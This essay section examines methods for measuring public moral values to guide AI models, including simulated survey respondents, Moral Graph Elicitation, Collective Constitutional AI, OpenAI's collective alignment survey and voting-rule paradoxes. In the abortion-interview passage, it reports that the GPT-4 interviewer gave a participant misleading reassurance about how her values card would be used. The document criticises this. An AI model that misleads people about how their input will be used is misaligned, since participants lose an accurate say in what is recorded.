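Simulated answers can still be useful if researchers also survey some real people. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The researchers simulate the whole population, and also simulate each person they survey without showing the model that person's new answers. They then calculate

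corrected share = human share + λ × (simulated share in the population − simulated share among the people surveyed)

The weight λ (lambda) depends on how well the simulation predicts individual answers. The best value is the correlation between simulated and human answers, multiplied by the standard deviation of the human answers and divided by that of the simulated ones.

Suppose 55% of 500 randomly chosen adults call factory farming wrong. Simulations of the same 500 people give 67%, and simulations of 50,000 adults from across the population give 68%. If the correlation is 0.6, λ is 0.6 × 0.497 / 0.470 ≈ 0.63, and the corrected share is

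55% + 0.63 × (68% − 67%) ≈ 55.6%

The simulation was 12 points too high for the people surveyed, but that error affects both simulated figures, so it cancels out. The remaining difference arises because the 500 people included slightly too few of the kinds of people who tend to object. The margin of error falls from about 4.4 points to 3.5.

The correction removes the share of the variance that the simulation can predict, which is the square of the correlation between simulated and human answers. With a very large simulated population, 500 human answers then give an estimate as precise as 500 / (1 − correlation²) human answers would without the correction.

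| Correlation between simulated and human answers | Equivalent number of people surveyed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 |
| 0.4 | 595 |
| 0.6 | 781 |
| 0.8 | 1,389 |

Simulating a whole country saves the cost of about 21 interviews at the correlation of 0.2 found for digital twins. Because people answer inconsistently, no simulation could correlate with a single rating of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's moral dilemmas at more than about 0.81. At that limit, the 500 answers would be as informative as about 1,470 answers without simulation.

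The method works only if the people surveyed are a random sample of the population. Like weighting, it can't remove a bias that doesn't show up in people's profiles. Researchers who want figures for separate groups also need enough real people in each one. If a survey of 500 people includes only 15 Muslims, that is too few to measure how far off the simulation is for Muslims.

### Why simulation alone can't reveal a change in values

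Suppose 50% of people call factory farming wrong in March, a documentary about a chicken farm comes out in May, and 60% call it wrong in June. Digital twins built from the March answers would probably still give a figure near 50%. Researchers could describe the documentary to the model and use it to predict the change in opinion, but they would have to survey people in June to check the prediction. A random sample of 1,000 people in each month would easily detect the change, since the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points.

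The 2026 Senate test may show the same weakness. Its simulated voters started from the 2024 election result and underestimated support for the Democrats, who did much better in 2026. Polls also underestimated Democratic support, but by less.

Simulations can also show a change of opinion that never took place. Bisbee and colleagues got different results over three months from the same prompt and the same simulated people. As with AI interviewers, researchers would have to run the old and new models side by side to tell whether a difference came from a software update or a change of opinion.

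## Projects that collect public values to guide AI models

A survey finding that 58% of adults call factory farming wrong doesn't specify how an AI model should reply when a farmer asks it for advice. Developers first have to turn people's answers into an alignment target, which is data they can train a model to follow. The target may be a large set of people's choices between chatbot replies, a list of principles, or a map of which values people consider wiser than others, and each of these forms leaves out some of what people said.

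### One interview about abortion

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that uses an AI interviewer to build such a map. They tried it on 500 Americans from Prolific who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. The second is about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and the third is about the weapons used in the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

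The method defines a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, provided it matters to them for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper talk. Only the intimacy counts towards a value, because being open matters only as a means to an end.

One participant began by saying that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When the interviewer asked about her own experience, the participant said that as a student she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, but that her faith had since matured. Asked what she paid attention to when looking back, she mentioned her fear, other people's feelings and the consequences, and later the guidance she finds in the Bible. From this, GPT-4 drafted a "values card" titled "Religious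 Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

She would accept the card only if it applied just to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The interviewer replied that the card was about her personal values and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. She objected again but finally agreed to it "only with fellow Christians", and the interviewer thanked her for submitting her value.

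The card she saw contains no such condition. The interviewer's reassurance was also misleading, because the project's purpose is to build a shared target from everybody's cards. Anyone reading only the card would conclude that she wants ChatGPT to support people in whatever religion they hold, which she had objected to. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants arrived at a card, but this interview shows that a card can leave out what the participant cared about most.

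### From cards to a moral graph

The system then merges cards that seem to express the same value, and GPT-4 writes short stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to another. One story for the homework question starts from a card called "Inspiring Discipline". The narrator sticks to routines and feels exhausted, then talks to a friend about astronomy and discovers that curiosity works better than discipline did. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If most people say the narrator of this story did, the system adds an arrow to the graph from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", labelled with the context where it applies, in this case when motivation is a problem. The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows.

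GPT-4 writes each story to make the change look like progress. It could as easily have written the reverse story, in which someone chases every new interest, finishes nothing, and then learns the worth of discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge not knowing how far a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by giving the reverse story to a random half of participants. If 70% of one half thought the move to curiosity was wise and 65% of the other half thought the same of the move to discipline, the votes would mostly reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

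To pick the winning value in each context, the researchers used PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a high-ranking value. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B and C, and D wiser than A. In a graph this simple, with the usual settings, each value's score is 0.15 plus 0.85 times the sum of the scores of the values pointing to it.

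| Value | Arrows pointing to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B | None | 0.15 |
| C | None | 0.15 |
| A | From B and C | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 ≈ 0.41 |
| D | From A | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 ≈ 0.49 |

D has one arrow and A has two, but D wins because it inherits part of A's support. This is reasonable only if people who think D is wiser than A, and A is wiser than B, would also think D is wiser than B.

The researchers hoped that PageRank would move the values of people with relevant experience up the ranking. They used a language model to find 60 interviews whose participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the ranking as the researchers added more participants' judgements. When they counted direct votes instead, it fell slightly. The evidence is limited, since the value came from only about 13 of the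 60 interviews, but it shows that the counting method can change which value ranks first.

### What the 89% figures mean

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed people where their value was in the graph, alongside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. For comparison, the researchers ran two consultations of 300 people each on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Moral Graph Elicitation got better ratings on every relevant question.

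The paper's appendix describes the second 89% differently, as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. That would be a much stronger result, because someone can think it fair that their value lost and still believe their value was wiser.

Neither figure shows that the cards are accurate. Participants' tendency to agree with whatever they are asked, or their politeness after about 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer, could have raised both figures. A card could also be so general that it suits nearly everyone. To check, researchers could show some participants a card from a stranger's interview on the same question. If 80% of them also said that it expressed what they cared about, the 89% would be weak evidence that the cards are accurate.

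In a test by Klingefjord and colleagues, participants saw a mixture of cards from all three questions and chose the ones that would be wise to apply to their own question. They picked 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are too vague to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework.

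### Predicting a person's next judgement

A better test of an interview is whether it helps predict what the person will say about new cases. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran this test with 388 people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. The topics were which articles to recommend to someone, which email addresses a website should accept, and when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

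Some participants wrote a paragraph about their views. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked them open questions, asked yes/no questions or invented cases for them to judge, such as stealing from a large corporation to feed one's family. Everyone then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 predicted the answers from the paragraph or the interview. If it gave "yes" a probability of 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers calculated this score for every minute of the interview, so a method also did better if GPT-4 learned quickly from it.

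On stealing bread, all three kinds of interview led to significantly better predictions than GPT-4 made without information about the person. The yes/no questions also led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs, but that difference was not statistically significant. With 20 to 30 people per method on each topic, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. The AI interviews therefore captured some information about people's moral views, but may have captured no more than people could have written down themselves in the same time.

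People who write down their own views can also leave out exceptions they would accept. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Similarly, someone could write that stealing is always wrong but excuse a father who steals to feed his starving child. Asking about particular cases can reveal such exceptions before a developer trains a model on the general rule.

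The new cases came only minutes after the interview, so repeating the test a month later would be more demanding. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated people, which worked fairly well for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgements.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges possible replies against written principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,002 US adults to write and vote on such principles on the online platform Polis, without an AI interviewer. The sample was representative in age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

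Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything that training couldn't achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That left 275 statements, including some of the 21 the researchers had written as examples.

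Huang and colleagues chose among the statements using a score that is higher when both groups of participants tend to agree. Polis had sorted participants into these groups by how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score is the estimated chance that a member of the first group agrees with it, multiplied by the estimated chance that a member of the second group does. The following statements and figures are invented.

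| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should correct past injustices | 90% | 50% | 76% | 0.45 |
| The AI should explain its reasoning | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The score ranks the second statement above the first, although the first would win a simple vote. This protects the smaller group, but the result also depends on how many groups the software finds. The researchers accepted statements scoring above about 0.72, which requires roughly 85% support in both groups. With three groups, 85% support in each would give only 0.61, and the statement would fail. They chose the cut-off to give the public constitution 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and they write that no "true" threshold exists.

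They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine areas tested, and when asked about contentious topics it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. However, the researchers had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, so they couldn't show that the public got the behaviour it had voted for.

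The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than thousands of choices by paid workers. Klingefjord and colleagues object that many of the principles have little content. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should always do the right thing, even if they disagree about what that is. A score that rewards broad agreement will tend to favour vague statements like this one.

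### OpenAI's survey and the changes it made

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects instead of commenting on the document. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. Three of the replies represented different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

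A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement doesn't necessarily show that people agree with the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, so even without reading the document, it might have ranked the replies much as people do. Comparing its rankings with and without the document would settle this. If agreement were 78% without it, for example, the document would have contributed almost nothing to the result.

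The company tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether it improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the answers and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want ChatGPT to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated approach missed this. The company did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have recognised the proposals as their own.

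OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, one change clarified that ChatGPT may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, party or politician. OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that many participants supported. It rejected allowing political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of mass political targeting, and postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account.

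There is a good argument for the first refusal, since someone ranking four replies to a single prompt has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends a million tailored messages. But the refusals also show that participants were advising the company. The company decided which advice to take, and the change it adopted clarified an existing rule.

### Projects from 2026

OpenAI has continued this work. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that pairs contested prompts with the criteria people gave for a good answer. Scores based on these criteria were at least somewhat predictive of rankings that the researchers had not used to construct the scores. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

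In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, an earlier survey in which English-speaking online workers from 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. The most common request was truthfulness, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

People who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Some wanted claims backed by expert consensus, and others wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds. A few wanted answers that included unpopular views they thought "political correctness" suppressed. A model couldn't satisfy all of them with one answer to a question such as whether vaccines are safe.

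| Subject | Share who mentioned it | Of these, in favour | Of these, against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving like a human | 15% | 57% | 33% |
| Guardrails on what the AI will say | 11% | 65% | 23% |

Like those from Anthropic's interviews, these percentages count only the values people thought to mention, in answers that averaged 40 words. The answers were also hard to classify. Two human coders reached a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For a value that half of people mention, that would mean the coders agreed on about 75% of answers. An AI interviewer could help with both problems by asking people what they mean by "truthful" and whether they care about values they haven't mentioned.

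Some researchers want governments to lead these projects because they think a public body has a mandate that a company lacks. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries building their own "sovereign" models should draft a constitution with the public, test it and keep revising it. Projects that collect public values seem to have had little influence so far. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, finds that large AI companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have adopted them meaningfully.

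### How the counting rule shapes the public's values

Even if researchers recorded everyone's views perfectly, they would still have to combine them. Suppose three people rank the ways a chatbot could respond when someone asks whether factory farming is wrong.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Give an opinion | Present both sides | Decline to answer |
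| Ben | Present both sides | Decline to answer | Give an opinion |
| Carla | Decline to answer | Give an opinion | Present both sides |

Each ranking makes sense. Ben doesn't want chatbots to push their views, while Carla would rather they avoided the subject but thinks false balance is worse than an honest opinion. Now compare the options in pairs:

- An opinion beats both sides, with the votes of Ana and Carla.
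- Both sides beats declining, with the votes of Ana and Ben.
- Declining beats an opinion, with the votes of Ben and Carla.

Each of the three options loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority preference is circular even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. If the organisers hold a vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so they can choose the "public value" by setting the order of the votes.

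Cycles are not very common. If three people ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur in 1 case out of 18. But the result can depend on the counting rule even when there is no cycle. Suppose 100 people rank the same three options.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Give an opinion | Present both sides | Decline to answer |
| 35 | Decline to answer | Present both sides | Give an opinion |
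| 25 | Present both sides | Decline to answer | Give an opinion |

If the option with the most first-choice votes wins, the chatbot gives an opinion, with 40 votes. If the two leading options go to a run-off, the chatbot declines to answer, by 60 votes to 40. If the winner has to beat each rival head to head, the chatbot presents both sides, which beats giving an opinion by 60 to 40 and declining by 65 to 35. A company could truthfully describe any of these results as what the public wants. A careful project would choose its voting rule before seeing the votes and report whether other rules would have given a different result.

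Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in their moral graph, and left it out when they combined the results. This is weak evidence that people's values fit together, because the graph has only 100 arrows for the 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 values, and a cycle can appear only among values that participants have compared. The researchers expect more cycles on questions where one side's gain is the other's loss. For those questions, they suggest giving people separate models or falling back on a vote.

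### From survey answers to how AI should behave

These projects rely on an argument with three premises:

1. People can report their moral judgements.
2. Those reports reveal their values.
3. AI models should follow the combined values of the people they affect.

Asking people about their values can produce errors. People waver on hard cases, an interviewer can influence them, and those who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. Researchers can reply that they can measure many of these errors, and that a report doesn't have to be perfect to be informative. For example, Li and colleagues' interviews improved predictions of people's moral judgements. This reply works well for questions that most people answer consistently, but less well for contested ones such as abortion, where developers most need guidance.

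*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) challenges the second premise in cases where people report preferences. A ranking, like the shopper's purchase, shows what someone chose but not why, and the reason may be social pressure, addiction or a passing fad. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings make a reasoned disagreement look like a difference in taste.

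Edelman and colleagues propose a remedy they call thick models of value, which record reasons and the connections between values. They acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical. One example is the values cards in Moral Graph Elicitation, a method invented by three of the core contributors.

A thicker model also gives its designers more influence, because their theory determines what counts as a value. The woman in the abortion interview started with the moral judgement that abortion is murder. The method treats such statements as ideological and looks for something more personal behind them. The winning value in her part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. That may be sensible guidance for a chatbot, but it leaves out the judgement that abortion is wrong.

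An older objection to the third premise is that a view doesn't become right because many people hold it. An accurate survey of a society that accepted slavery would have found support for slavery. Moral Graph Elicitation is meant to avoid this problem by looking for the wisest values instead of the most popular ones, but the participants decide which values are wiser, and they can all make the same moral mistake.

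A different reply does not depend on the public being right. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Huang and colleagues cite, argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, through a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. He rejects the alternative of finding the true moral theory and programming it into machines, because people disagree too much about what that theory is. On this view, public input makes an AI model's behaviour legitimate, just as an election gives a government the right to govern even if the voters chose badly.

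A project can measure people's values accurately without being legitimate. For example, a company might infer its users' values perfectly from their private chats and train a model on them without telling anyone, which would give the users no say. People may also accept the result of an open and fair vote that measures their values only roughly. But legitimacy still requires some accuracy, because people haven't really had a say if the software garbles what they said or records a card that its author rejected.

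Legitimacy therefore needs separate evidence. Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish input legitimacy, which depends on whether the process consulted the right people and counted their views properly, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether the results are good compromises that people can check. There is some evidence of output legitimacy, since 89% of participants thought their value's position was fair. The researchers did not ask whether 500 Americans were the right group to consult, and a Nigerian user of ChatGPT might well say they weren't. Surveys on factory farming also cannot consult the animals affected.

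Participants also need a say in decisions that matter. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) identifies points throughout the development of an AI system at which the public could contribute, starting with whether to build it for a given purpose at all. The American projects and OpenAI's survey asked only how a chatbot should behave once it exists. A company that wants more than advice from the public could commit beforehand to adopting any proposal that reaches a stated level of support, apart from a published list of exceptions. It could also explain publicly each time it refuses a proposal.
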